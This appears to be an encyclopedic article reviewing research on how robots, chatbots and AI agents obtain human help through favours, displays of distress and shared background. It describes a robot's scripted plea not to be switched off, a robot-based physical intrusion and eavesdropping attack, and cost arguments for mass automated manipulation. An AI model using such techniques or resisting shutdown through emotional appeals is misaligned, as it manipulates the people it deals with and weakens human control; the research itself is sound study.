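# Social engineering of humans by machines: how robots and AI systems use reciprocity, empathy and shared background to get help

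## What it means for a machine to get help by social means

In social engineering of humans by machines, a robot, chatbot or AI agent uses social behaviour to get a person to do something for it. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as email, a browser or payments. The machine may do the person a favour first, show distress, or tell a backstory about its history, character or circumstances. It may also claim to share something with the person, such as a mood or membership of an in-group (a group the person identifies with, like a nation or a team). It may get money, time, labour, information or access to a building. Research on the subject comes mainly from human-robot interaction, which studies how people behave around robots, and from information security, which includes the study of how attackers manipulate people. Most of the robot experiments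 are small.

In a Munich experiment reported in *Increasing Helpfulness towards a Robot by Emotional Adaption to the User*, Kühnlenz, Sosnowski and colleagues seated visitors one at a time in front of EDDIE, a robotic head with humanlike eyes and lips, the ears of a dragon lizard and the crown of a cockatoo. EDDIE played a guessing game with each visitor, announced that the experiment was over, and then asked for help labeling pictures of doors, windows and stairs. The task was voluntary and the list was long, but many visitors stayed and typed in dozens of labels.

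### Terms

Social engineering means getting a person to act, disclose something or grant access by using their social habits and feelings, without breaking a technical barrier. The term comes from information security. In *Robot Social Engineering*, Postnikoff (2020) gives the example of a thief who tells an employee outside a locked building that he is a new hire, late for work, and has forgotten his key. The employee sympathizes and lets him in. Postnikoff defines robot social engineering as a robot using social skills to manipulate people towards some end, and counts only machines with a physical body as robots. The wider definition of social engineering doesn't require a body, so it also covers chatbots and AI agents.

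Compliance is doing what a requester asks, whether or not one's opinions change. A visitor who labels eighty pictures for a robot and still thinks it ridiculous has complied. Prosocial behaviour is action that benefits another, which in this field is a machine or appears to be one. Robotics researchers have mostly asked how robots can improve people's lives, but IWM's *Prosocial behavior towards artificial agents*, a doctoral project in Tübingen that ran from 2021 to January 2025, examined when people help robots. The term "prosocial" is odd here because a robotic head gains nothing from a label, while the people who own it or collect its data do.

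Empathy includes both understanding another's state, which psychologists call cognitive empathy, and sharing the feeling, which they call affective empathy. With machines, one can easily occur without the other. A person can understand that a delivery robot "needs" somebody to open a door without feeling anything for it. The norm of reciprocity is the social rule that people should return favours. An easy escape is a situation in which a person can walk away from a request with few consequences. Kühnlenz and colleagues point out that most encounters with robots are like this, which makes the help people give more informative.

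People help machines on very different terms. A passer-by who points a lost robot towards the station gives help. A worker who labels pictures for a wage sells it, and the wage is enough to explain why. Someone who follows a robot's instructions because the robot speaks for an employer obeys a command. The employee at the locked door believes he is giving help, but the thief has obtained it by deceit, because the colleague he meant to help does not exist. Actual cases mix these terms. EDDIE's visitors gave their labels, but they had already set aside at least forty minutes for an experiment that normally took no more than twenty, and the purpose that EDDIE named for the labels (better orientation for robots in cities) seems to have been a cover story. Other things besides deceit can also turn a fair request into manipulation.

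### Computers as social actors

The best-known account of why people respond socially to machines is the Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) thesis, which Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford developed in the early 1990s. According to CASA, people apply social rules to machines that show social cues, even when they know they are dealing with machines. These cues include language, a voice, a face, and a role that people normally fill, such as teacher.

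The founding experiment, which Nass's group published in 1994, was about politeness. People judge someone's work more kindly when that person asks them than when a third party does. The researchers had students work through a tutoring session on a computer and take a quiz. The computer then marked the quiz and praised its own teaching. Ten students rated the computer's performance on that same computer, ten on an identical one in another room, and ten with pencil and paper. The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one.

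Nass and his colleagues attributed such results to unthinking habit. In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Moon describe politeness and reciprocity as overlearned behaviours, so well practised that people show them towards computers too. Reeves and Nass added an evolutionary reason, arguing that human brains evolved in a world where only living creatures behaved socially and have not had time to adapt to anything else. If that is right, everybody should show the effect, and experience with computers should not weaken it.

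Another possibility is that people believe, at some level, that the machine has a mind. This would be anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits such as feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Nass and Moon rejected this explanation, and participants in the Stanford experiments insisted that they were not being polite to a computer. Their denial does not settle the question, because anthropomorphism may itself be quick and unreflective. If it is, the two explanations are more similar.

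Participants may also be polite to a machine because they don't want to offend the researcher or whoever made it. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested a version of this idea, in which people respond to an unseen programmer. All participants had the same interaction with a computer, but the researchers told some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. If people think of the programmer anyway, the label should make no difference. The 1994 study guarded against hints from the experimenter more simply, by having the computer call itself "this computer", never "I", and giving it no face or voice. Robot experiments cannot easily copy that precaution, because a robot that talks and smiles clearly reminds participants that people made it. In Munich the instructor left the room before EDDIE began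 to speak, which removed the audience, though participants may still have had one in mind.

People may also be friendly to a talking machine because it is new to them. Kühnlenz and colleagues cite earlier street trials in which curious passers-by started many of the conversations with a robot, and they warn that this curiosity may later turn into rejection. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) cites further signs that the effect of novelty fades. Children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage had diminished after three weeks. Adults who talked to a chatbot over three weeks gave lower scores for intimacy and likability with each conversation.

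Which of these explanations is right affects how well the method would work outside the laboratory. If people help a machine out of habit, it would work on a commuter in a hurry as well as on a student in a laboratory. If they help out of courtesy to the experimenter, that motive would be absent where there is no experimenter. If they help because the machine is new to them, an attacker would find the method weaker every year.

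### Failed replications

Heyselaar also repeated the 1994 experiment as closely as possible, using the original scripts, with 132 participants in the Netherlands whose average age was just under 23. The computer offered the same twenty facts about American culture, gave the same quiz, told everyone that they had answered eight of twelve questions correctly, and praised itself. The average rating was 5.7 whether participants answered on the same computer or another one. Nass's group had also found that answers varied less among students who used the same computer, which they took as a sign of white lies. Heyselaar did not find that difference either.

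A sample of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). The 1994 difference, calculated from its test statistic, was about three times as large. The replication was therefore very unlikely to miss an effect of the original size, though it could have missed a small one.

Heyselaar concludes that CASA may hold only for emergent technology, but also raises another explanation that fits the scores. If people had stopped being polite to computers, one would expect the rating on the same computer to fall towards 4.5. It stayed where it was, and the rating on the *other* computer rose. This could happen if participants now assume that all computers share their data, and are therefore polite to both. Comparing raw scores across thirty years and two countries is shaky, and Heyselaar calls for follow-up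 studies that measure such assumptions directly.

The CASA effect seems to depend on age. According to the preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show it, while older adults do, particularly those between 43 and 51. The preprint attributes this to familiarity and desensitisation to social cues from computers. A typical 47-year-old has used computers for longer than a 22-year-old has been alive, so familiarity cannot simply mean years of use and would have to mean growing up with machines that talk to people.

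The evidence for CASA is not much better for robots than for desktop computers, even though robots are newer and show far more social cues, which ought to make them the easier case. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) conceptually replicated *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) with a social robot, and their data did not support the hypotheses. According to *"Superhuman" Robots in Teams* (2025), scholars have proposed that CASA may need revising because the rules for dealing with robots may diverge from those for dealing with people as robots become more advanced.

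There is less evidence on chatbots, but it supports the thesis slightly more. In *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of a 2019 experiment, a more human tone in a chatbot's messages still increased social presence, the feeling of being with someone, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that CASA should apply to large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, because they are still emerging and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer could. This is still only an expectation, and if novelty drives the effect, it will fade as people get used to the models.

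The politeness studies, old and new, measured ratings. They did not test whether people would help a machine, for example by labelling a picture or opening a door, so their failure to replicate does not show that people refuse to help robots. But the failure means that "people treat computers like people" is too weak a premise to support claims about favours or pleading, and that each such claim needs its own experiment.

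### How researchers measure help

The best measures record how much effort, time or money the helper gives up. Kühnlenz and colleagues gave one point per labelled picture, from 0 to 80, and made the task dull so that the score would reflect helpfulness rather than enjoyment. Other experimenters count the minutes a person keeps working, which is simple but makes slow workers look generous. Donating money is a clearer cost when participants use their own than when the experimenter has just given it to them. Sometimes the measure is only whether the person did what was asked, which doesn't show how much they helped but is close to what an attacker cares about.

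Many studies only ask people whether they would help, which is weaker evidence than whether they actually do. Saying yes takes no effort. People often have to imagine the situation from a description or a video, so they don't feel the awkwardness of keeping a robot waiting or the pressure of an appointment they are about to miss. They may also say yes out of politeness, the same bias that Nass's group set out to study. People can also understate how they behave. The Stanford participants denied being polite, although their own ratings showed that they were.

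Ratings of liking, trust or empathy are even less direct evidence that a robot can get people to do something. The 84 participants in the Munich experiment filled in one questionnaire about their general tendency to empathise and another about their empathy towards the robot EDDIE. Neither score had a detectable influence on how many pictures they labelled.

### The Wizard of Oz method

Many robots in these experiments are less capable than they appear. In the Wizard of Oz method, a person hidden behind a screen or in another room follows the conversation and chooses what the robot says or does next, often from a list of prepared lines. The participant usually assumes that the robot is acting on its own. During EDDIE's small talk, an investigator picked the reply that best fitted the visitor's answer to "How are you?", but software ran the guessing game that followed.

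The method lets researchers study a social effect before anyone has built a machine that can produce it, and it avoids speech recognition failures that would add noise to the results. However, participants are responding to human judgement and timing. The results therefore show how people treat a machine that understands them, and no such machine was on sale for most of the period in which researchers ran these experiments. Language models have since brought real machines much closer to the simulated ones in conversation, but they have helped less with physical tasks such as finding a door and going through it.

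Hiding a robot's operator can help an attacker. In the TechTarget interview *Robot social engineering works because people personify robots* (2018), Postnikoff explains that people see each robot as an individual, and that when a normally autonomous robot behaves oddly, they rarely suspect that someone has taken it over. One of Postnikoff's attacks needs only a small robot of the vacuum-cleaner type, some snacks and a nameplate with the name of someone likely to be in the room. Postnikoff uses a phone app to drive the robot against a locked door a few times, so that it seems to knock. If someone lets it in, Postnikoff can watch and listen through its camera and microphones. Postnikoff doesn't say in the interview how often this works.

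## Reciprocity: when a machine does a favour first

Under the norm of reciprocity, a simple way to get help is to do the other person a favour first. Someone who receives an unrequested favour, such as a drink or a useful piece of information, feels indebted, which is mildly unpleasant. When the requester then asks for something, agreeing is the easiest way to get rid of that feeling. The norm doesn't set how much to give back, so the second favour can be much larger than the first. Someone who accepts a coffee from a new colleague may find it hard to refuse to cover that colleague's Saturday shift.

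It is doubtful that people would feel indebted to a machine. People feel indebted partly because the giver gave something up, and a computer that runs a search gives up nothing visible. They also assume that the giver could have chosen not to help, whereas a program does what somebody built it to do. And a machine doesn't suffer if nobody repays it. But if reciprocity is an overlearned habit, as the CASA thesis holds, people would return the favour without considering any of this.

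### Favours followed by requests

In the first experiment on this, *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) of Nass's group at Stanford gave 76 people two tasks that seemed unrelated. In the first task, a computer appeared to search the web for information the participant needed. Half the participants got very useful results and half got mediocre ones. In the second task, a computer asked for help creating a colour palette to match human perception, and participants compared colours on the screen for as long as they liked. Half did this on the computer that had run their search, and half on another, identical computer.

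People who had received useful results made 11.0 comparisons on average if they stayed with the same computer and 5.9 if they moved to the other one. Those who stayed also worked longer (104 seconds instead of 60) and got more of the comparisons right. Both groups had received equally good help, so a general willingness to help after a successful search cannot explain the difference. People seem to have treated the debt as owed to one particular machine. After mediocre results, people who stayed with the same computer made more mistakes than people who moved, which Fogg and Nass call retaliation. They reported no measure of felt debt, but they did report greater happiness among people who repaid the helpful computer.

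The size of the effect is hard to determine. Fogg and Nass's short conference paper gives no standard deviations. For the number of comparisons, it reports a t value of 14.6 (t expresses the difference between two averages relative to the scatter in the data). With 19 people in each group, that implies a gap of almost five standard deviations, so nearly everyone who stayed with the helpful computer would have done more comparisons than nearly everyone who moved. That is unlikely, because people's patience with a dull task varies so much. The figure may be a mislabelled F value, a related statistic, in which case the gap is about 1.2 standard deviations. That would still be large, but the paper is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

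In Lee and Liang's *The Role of Reciprocity in Verbally Persuasive Robots* (2016), participants played a trivia game with a robot teammate that either helped them or failed to help, then made a request. *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?* (Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues, 2023) cites this experiment as a sign that people reciprocate to robots much as they do to humans. That reading is generous, because comparing a helpful robot with an unhelpful one doesn't show how people would have treated a human teammate. The comparison also doesn't show whether the help raised compliance or the failure to help lowered it.

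In *Understanding reciprocity in human–robot interactions through completion of a pregiving favor* (Moberg, Downs and colleagues, 2024), a robot asked people to buy something, which is closer to what a fraudster would want. Pepper, a humanoid robot, did a favour for some of the 72 participants and later asked all of them to buy raffle tickets. The researchers counted the tickets they bought and measured activity in the facial muscles used to smile and frown. People who had received the favour were more likely to buy tickets. Buying a raffle ticket isn't quite a gift, though, since the buyer may win something.

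### A favour that reduced help

Sandoval, Brandstetter and colleagues (2016), in *Can a Robot Bribe a Human?*, borrowed the two-task design from Fogg and Nass and got the opposite result. In Christchurch, New Zealand, 60 people each played twenty rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a small humanoid robot called NAO, and earned 50 cents for every win. With half of them, the robot deliberately lost several rounds by changing its gesture when it was about to win or draw, which raised their winnings by 20% to 25%. At intervals the robot also said either "Enjoy the extra money" or "I need your help later", and it used the same two styles of speech with the people it played fairly. Afterwards it asked each participant to help fill its image database by describing icons aloud. There were 150 icons, and the robot gave no feedback.

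Almost everyone agreed to help (57 of 60), but people who had received the extra wins described only 5.5 icons on average, compared with 10.1 for people whose robot had played fairly. The generous robot still got a slightly higher average liking rating (4.4 against 4.2), so liking was a poor measure of whether the bribe worked.

The bribe may have failed because few people saw it as a favour. The experimenters had firmly told participants to follow the rules and not to cheat the robot, but the robot then broke the rules itself. Of the 30 people it favoured, 11 mentioned this in a questionnaire. Five were confused, two found it kind, two were disappointed and two wanted to return the help. Sandoval and colleagues suggest that some took the bribe for a malfunction, and people tend to cooperate less with a robot that seems faulty.

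The wording mattered too. When the robot lost rounds on purpose and said it would need help later, people described 3.7 icons. When it played fairly and was equally direct, they described 13. With vaguer wording, they described about 7 icons whether or not the robot had bribed them. Perhaps saying that it would want help made the favour seem like part of a deal that people hadn't agreed to. But each version had only 15 participants, and the number of icons varied widely from person to person, so the pattern could easily change in a larger sample.

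### Asking for too much first

The door-in-the-face technique uses a concession as the favour. The requester first asks for something so large that nearly everyone refuses, and then asks for something smaller. The other person sees the smaller request as a concession and feels they should make one in return. Robert Cialdini and colleagues demonstrated the technique in 1975 by asking people to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre for two years, and then for two hours. When Genschow and colleagues repeated this recently, 54% of people who heard both requests agreed to at least one, compared with 25% of people who heard only the small request.

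Büttner and colleagues tried the technique with a humanoid robot called James in a pedestrian zone in Goslar, Germany. They invited 102 passers-by to talk to the robot and moved away during the conversation. James asked 53 of them to spend two hours a week for two years explaining German culture to international students. It then asked those who declined to help at a single two-hour event. The other 49 heard only the smaller request.

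Surprisingly, 13 of the 53 agreed to the two years. Another nine agreed to the single event, so 41.5% agreed to something. In the group that heard only the small request, 51.0% agreed. The difference could easily be chance (p = .34). Earlier studies left out anyone who accepted the large request. Büttner and colleagues rightly decline to rely on that method, because it removes the most willing people from one group and leaves them in the other. Here it would make the technique look harmful, since only 22.5% of those who refused the two years agreed to the event.

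The result is based on spoken promises. Several passers-by told the researchers they had only wanted to test the speech recognition and had answered at random. They also knew they were taking part in university research, because staff had recruited them and introduced the robot. These problems make it hard to tell whether the technique failed or was not tested properly.

There is also a reason to expect the technique to fail when a robot uses it. In one of Cialdini's experiments, a different person made the second request and the technique didn't work, presumably because that person had not conceded anything. Passers-by may not see a robot as conceding anything either, since they have no reason to think that James loses anything by settling for two hours instead of two years. By contrast, Lee and Liang found in 2019 that a robot could use the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a small request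 comes before a large one. That technique depends on people wanting to behave consistently, so the robot doesn't have to give anything up.

### Games in which people exploit machines

Economists study reciprocity through games in which returning a favour costs real money. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine such experiments online and told each participant whether their partner was a person or an AI agent. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can then give them both 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Each point was worth two cents, so sharing cost the second player 60 cents. Among second players whose partner had trusted them, 75% shared with a person and 34% with an AI agent.

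Distrust cannot explain this gap, because second players chose after learning that their partner had cooperated. They had also expected about the same from both kinds of partner, with 79% predicting that a person would cooperate and 83% that an AI agent would. A wish to beat the machine doesn't explain it either. In another game, Stag Hunt, a player who betrays a cooperative partner ends up ahead of that partner but earns less than by cooperating. People in that game cooperated with AI agents (80%) about as often as with people (86%).

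Trusting somebody isn't necessarily kind, because a first player who expects to get 70 points is also acting in their own interest. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed a Reciprocity game in which one move is purely kind. Player one first passes the decision to player two, who can take a safe payoff or pass the decision back. Passing it back brings player two no extra reward and risks leaving them with nothing. Player one then chooses between two stars each and four stars for themselves, with each star worth 50 cents. When the partner was a person, 43% of players returned the kindness by splitting the stars, compared with 22% when it was an AI agent. People who took all four stars felt less guilty when the partner was an AI agent.

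Karpus and colleagues suggest that people cooperate partly because they recognise that others have given something up for them. A person who cooperates has had to weigh selfish interests against shared ones. People may think that an AI agent only does what its designers trained it to do, and so sacrifices nothing by cooperating.

Other researchers have found the same tendency, though its size varies widely. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) cites a review by March of more than 90 experiments, in which people tended to behave more selfishly when computer players were present. It also cites work by Cohn and colleagues, whose participants cheated about three times as much with a machine as with a person. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), people returned slightly less in a trust game when an AI had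 made the decision to trust them (an average of 2.35 against 2.55, about a seventh of a standard deviation). They also trusted the AI less to begin with (62% against 73%), unlike the participants of Karpus and colleagues.

*AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024) found that people cooperated with AI agents 49% of the time and with humans 52% of the time in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players choose at the same time and each can gain by betraying a cooperative partner. This difference could be due to chance. But people who betrayed an AI agent were more likely than those who betrayed a human to have expected their partner to cooperate, which means they were taking advantage of the AI and not just protecting themselves.

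The tendency also varies by country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with the earlier American participants in the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Trust game, 56% of Japanese second players shared with an AI agent, compared with 34% of Americans. When the first player was a person, 66% of Japanese second players shared, compared with 75% of Americans. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, while Americans rated theirs at 0.7.

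The experiment does not establish that Japanese people treat machines and humans alike, because with both games combined it had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one the researchers observed in Japan. The evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in America is much stronger, at least for the Trust game. Guilt might explain the difference between the countries, but the researchers asked about it only after people had made their choices, so they cannot tell whether it affected those choices.

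### Why the two sets of results can both be true

Fogg and Nass compared a helpful computer with a different computer, while Karpus and colleagues compared an AI agent with a person. A machine's favour can therefore earn more help than no favour and still earn less than a person's favour would. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment in *Algorithm exploitation*, 54% of participants who expected the AI agent to cooperate did so themselves, compared with 16% of those who expected it to betray them, according to the paper's counts. This looks like reciprocity towards a machine, although participants may also have assumed that their partner would do whatever they were planning to do themselves. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, calls the general pattern a "machine penalty", in which people treat a cooperative machine as less entitled to fair treatment in return.

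The studies also differed in how much people had to give up to repay the machine. At Stanford, people who had already come to the laboratory worked 44 seconds longer for the helpful computer. Sharing in the Trust game cost participants 60 cents, more than their fixed payment for taking part. People may be willing to repay a machine as long as doing so takes almost no time or money.

The games also did not include a request for help. A participant in the Trust game could keep the money without speaking to anyone, while Pepper's participants had to respond to a robot that had just asked them for something. Karpus and colleagues note that a self-driving car cannot give other drivers an angry look, so people who take advantage of one escape a mild form of punishment. In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo found that people who worked with robots did less than people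 who worked with humans, especially when the team shared its pay. They attribute this to a lack of altruism towards robots and of social pressure from them. A robot that asks aloud and waits for an answer might restore some of that pressure, but none of these experiments compared a spoken request with a silent choice.

People's generosity towards a machine also depends on who they think will benefit. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, participants decided how much money to share with a machine. They were willing to share almost twice as much when they knew that another person would receive the machine's earnings as when they had no information about the earnings, because people without that information tend to assume whatever suits them. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, the published version of the research,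 compares payoff rules among 1,198 people. Its review of more than 160 earlier studies found that researchers differed drastically in how they set up the machine's payoffs and what they told participants about them. These differences may explain some of the disagreement between the games.

In the experiments with requests, agreeing to help usually benefited people. A colour palette suited to human eyes is useful to people, and James was recruiting volunteers for students. In the 2021 and 2025 games, the AI agent's points were mostly worth nothing to anyone. Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI agent earned money for an institution, but these participants still exploited it in the Trust game. An institution may be too remote, and people may need to picture a person who would lose out.

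The machine penalty also depends on people knowing that they are dealing with a machine. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* cites a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which a bot got less cooperation once people learned what it was, even though it behaved cooperatively. A chatbot that passes for a person could therefore get the greater reciprocity that people show each other. A machine that discloses what it is may be able to use rewards and punishments instead, since Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) found in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners assumed to be machines* that these can reduce the bias.

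### What cheap favours change

To see what these results would mean on a larger scale, one can calculate the extra help per 1,000 people approached:

extra acts of help = 1,000 × (compliance rate with the favour − compliance rate without it)

| Experiment | With favour or concession | Without | Extra acts per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cialdini and colleagues, three experiments, human requester | 50–54% | 17–33% | +184 to +333 |
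| Genschow and colleagues, human requester | 53.5% | 24.7% | +289 |
| Büttner and colleagues, robot requester | 41.5% | 51.0% | −95 |
| Sandoval and colleagues, robot that threw rounds | 93.3% | 96.7% | −33 |

The minus signs mean the robots would have got fewer agreements by using the method. The 95% margin of error for the Goslar result runs from about 290 fewer agreements to 100 more, so the result doesn't prove that the concession did harm, but it is hard to reconcile with the gains that human requesters achieved. The last row depends on a single extra refusal. It also counts only whether people agreed, so it doesn't show that they described half as many icons.

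Fogg and Nass measured effort, so the same calculation for their study uses seconds. If the result held outside the laboratory, 1,000 people who each worked 44 seconds longer, too little for any of them to notice, would do about 12 hours of extra unpaid work in total.

A human who does favours for strangers has to spend time on each one. Suppose that a favour takes ten minutes and raises compliance by five percentage points. Doing it for 1,000 people takes 167 hours and produces 50 extra acts of help, or one for every three hours and 20 minutes of work. If software can do the same favour for one cent, each extra act costs 20 cents. Even if compliance rose by only half a percentage point, each would cost two dollars. These figures are invented, but in general a favour is worth doing when the added chance of compliance, multiplied by the value of the help, exceeds the cost of the favour. When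 that cost is close to zero, effects too small to be useful to a human con artist become profitable, including effects that most of these experiments could not detect.

Some favours may require no extra work. Fogg and Nass suggested that designers could describe what a system already does in a way that reminds users of the rule of reciprocity. They also suggested switching to a different agent after a poor performance, to avoid retaliation from the user. They meant this as advice for designing useful products, but a scammer could use it too. Software that has annoyed a victim can come back under another name, which is harder for a person to do face to face.

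Favours that involve money are harder to offer to many people. The researchers paid for NAO's extra wins, and that cost would grow with every participant. Information, advice and small digital tasks are much cheaper to give away, so machines are more likely to use them to get help in return.

Doing favours takes a machine little effort, which could also make the method less effective. If people repay a favour because somebody made a sacrifice, they have little reason to repay one that they know required none. They may feel even less obliged once they receive such favours every day. The experiments by Fogg and Nass, Sandoval and colleagues, and Büttner and colleagues couldn't test this, because each participant dealt with the machines in only one session.

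## Distress: pleading, sad faces and sounds of pain

A machine can also get help by appearing afraid, in pain or stuck, without first doing the person a favour. A person's distress is a strong reason to help, because they will suffer if nobody acts. Most people know that this reason doesn't apply to a robot, but a whimper or a sad face can still affect them.

A trembling arm or a pitiful sound may make people feel something before they think about its source. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, describe earlier research in which people showed signs of physical arousal while watching a video of someone torturing Pleo, a robot dinosaur. In a brain-scanning study, watching someone mistreat Pleo and watching someone mistreat a human produced similar activity in regions linked to emotion.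 Neither result shows that people would help the robot.

People may also help just to end their own discomfort. Crying is unpleasant to hear whatever produces it, and they may want to stop it as they would a smoke alarm. But they will help for this reason only when helping is easier than leaving, and on a street they can easily walk away.

Finally, people may be unsure whether the machine feels anything. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, researchers asked 65 people to hit the humanoid robot Pepper and then explain their reactions. Thirty-three described Pepper as a social presence or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain, though only 16 felt any connection to it. Seeing a robot harmed may add to the doubt. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) found that participants credited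 a robot with more capacity for pain when somebody harmed it. They found no evidence that a robot's ability to detect and simulate emotions made this effect stronger.

Even a small chance that a robot can suffer can matter if acting on it takes little effort. Someone who puts that chance at one in a hundred has good reason to leave the robot switched on if doing so has no downside, but much less reason to spend an afternoon working for it.

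### The robot that begged to stay on

Horstmann and colleagues tested a robot's plea on 85 people, nearly all of them students, at the University of Duisburg-Essen. Each spent about ten minutes alone with NAO, the small humanoid robot that played rock, paper, scissors in Christchurch. They planned a week of activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. They believed they were testing an algorithm, but an experimenter in another room chose the robot's replies.

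A voice over a loudspeaker then told them that they could switch the robot off if they wanted to. With 43 participants, NAO cried out "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not brighten up again. It stayed silent with the other 42. Thirteen of the 43 who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not.

By the same calculation as for favours above, that is 278 more people complying per 1,000, with a 95% margin of error from roughly 130 to 420. Human requesters achieved similar gains in the door-in-the-face experiments. Still, 30 of the 43 people who heard NAO beg switched it off.

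NAO's request was also easy to grant, because people only had to leave the robot on. Refusing took more effort, because about half of those who tried to switch it off needed more than one attempt, and 11 needed help from the experimenter.

The 14 people who left NAO on could each give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it because it had spoken of its fear, and six didn't want to act against its will. Three said they simply had a free choice. Two wondered whether the robot would keep talking to them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. They gave these reasons afterwards, so some may be justifications. The plea also combined an objection, a request and a statement of fear, so the experiment cannot show whether it would have worked as well without the fear.

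In the earlier conversation, NAO had been sociable with half the participants, joking about a pizza as big as itself and saying it looked forward to its birthday. With the others it had been functional, recording each answer and moving on. The type of conversation had no detectable influence on who left the robot on, although one would expect the sociable robot to be harder to switch off. It did affect how long people hesitated before switching it off. After a plea, they waited 14.4 seconds on average if the robot had been functional and 6.2 seconds if it had been sociable. Without a plea, they waited four to five seconds in both cases.

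A long pause is weak evidence of pity. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that people needed time to make sense of an emotional outburst from such a machinelike robot because it contradicted their impression of it. This explanation is plausible, but the average may depend on a few people, since the standard deviation in that group was 15.4 seconds. The comparison also leaves out everyone who kept the robot on, who were the people the plea affected most.

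People who liked the robot more did not pause longer either, but they reported more stress afterwards. People with very negative attitudes towards robots paused for about the same time whether or not NAO pleaded, which is hard to explain if the reaction is purely automatic.

Horstmann and colleagues acknowledge that the participants probably knew somebody was observing them, and some may not have wanted to look cruel. An observer can also make people treat a robot worse by giving orders. In a copy of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told people to give a robot increasingly strong electric shocks. They showed compassion for the robot and were uncomfortable, but according to Horstmann and colleagues, every participant went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in Milgram's corresponding experiment with a human victim. *Exploring The Abuse Of Robots* (2008)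 concludes from this experiment that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing other people.

### Shaking a robot or doing a boring task

Leaving a robot switched on takes no effort, so a better test is whether people will do something unpleasant to spare a robot. Marieke Wieringa tested this in doctoral research at Radboud University in the Netherlands. According to Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?*, participants in one experiment could either do a boring task or shake a robot, and the longer they shook it, the less of the task they had to do. Most people had no problem shaking a silent robot, but once it made pitiful sounds they chose the boring task.

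In other tests, Wieringa and her colleagues asked participants to shake a robot violently, or showed them videos of people treating robots well or badly. Participants were less willing to shake a robot again after it had reacted as if in pain. They also felt guiltier about mistreating a robot that simulated distress.

The size of the effect is unclear. Radboud's account was written for the public and gives no sample sizes or percentages, so "most people" could mean 55% or 95%. But the experiment shows that people accepted tedious work because of a sound a machine made.

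Participants accepted the boring task to avoid hurting the robot themselves, rather than to relieve suffering they had come across. The sounds began when participants shook the robot, and they could prevent the sounds by putting it down.

### Stuck robots that ask for a push

Delivery robots sometimes need help because snow stops them, people block their way, or they cannot press the button at a pedestrian crossing. Yu, Hoggenmueller and Tomitsch (2024), in *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration*, describe passers-by in Estonia who helped robots through heavy snow without being asked. They also ran role-playing sessions with 17 people, mostly researchers and designers. One player sat inside a wheeled cardboard box with reflective walls and had to get help from a pedestrian without using words. The methods that came out of these sessions included displaying emotion, addressing passers-by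 directly and signalling where the robot was trying to go.

In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024), the same researchers, Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch, compared a sad face with other ways for a robot to get help. In virtual reality, 24 people met a delivery robot that needed them to step aside, press a traffic light button or push it free when it was stuck. The robot showed a sad face, asked aloud ("Please push me out of this spot") or projected a game onto the ground. In the game for freeing the robot, people chased Pac-Man ghosts by pushing it forward.

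The robot got help in 209 of 216 encounters. Nobody refused to step aside, two people didn't press the button, and five didn't push. Only two people refused because pushing was too much work, and both had heard the spoken request. Those who refused after a sad face or a game hadn't fully understood the request.

Ratings of willingness to help differed more between the methods. When the robot was stuck, people were most willing to help after the game, less willing after the sad face and least willing after the spoken request. For the two easier tasks, the method made no detectable difference. As tasks took more effort, willingness fell for the sad face and the spoken request but stayed about the same for the game. Two participants said the game took their minds off the pushing. However, people pushed a weightless robot with handheld controllers, so the effort was partly imaginary.

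Yu and colleagues did not include a robot that got stuck and did nothing, so we can't tell how much the sad face added to the help people would have given anyway. People in Estonia helped robots stuck in the snow, which suggests that many would have helped a robot with no face.

In interviews, participants described mixed motives. Nine said that the sad face had made them feel empathy, and two petted the robot. Another helped only to get the encounter over with, explaining, "I don't want to see that sad face." This participant wanted to end their own discomfort, which led them to help just as empathy might have. Outside the laboratory, they could have escaped that discomfort by looking away and walking on.

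People also rated the robot with the sad face as less competent than the robot that spoke or the one that offered a game. They had less cognitive trust (trust based on a judgement of the robot's abilities) in it than in the robot that offered a game, but not detectably less than in the one that spoke. One participant compared the sad-faced robot to a baby and did not trust it to do much. Three felt manipulated, including one who thought it was pretending to be pitiable.

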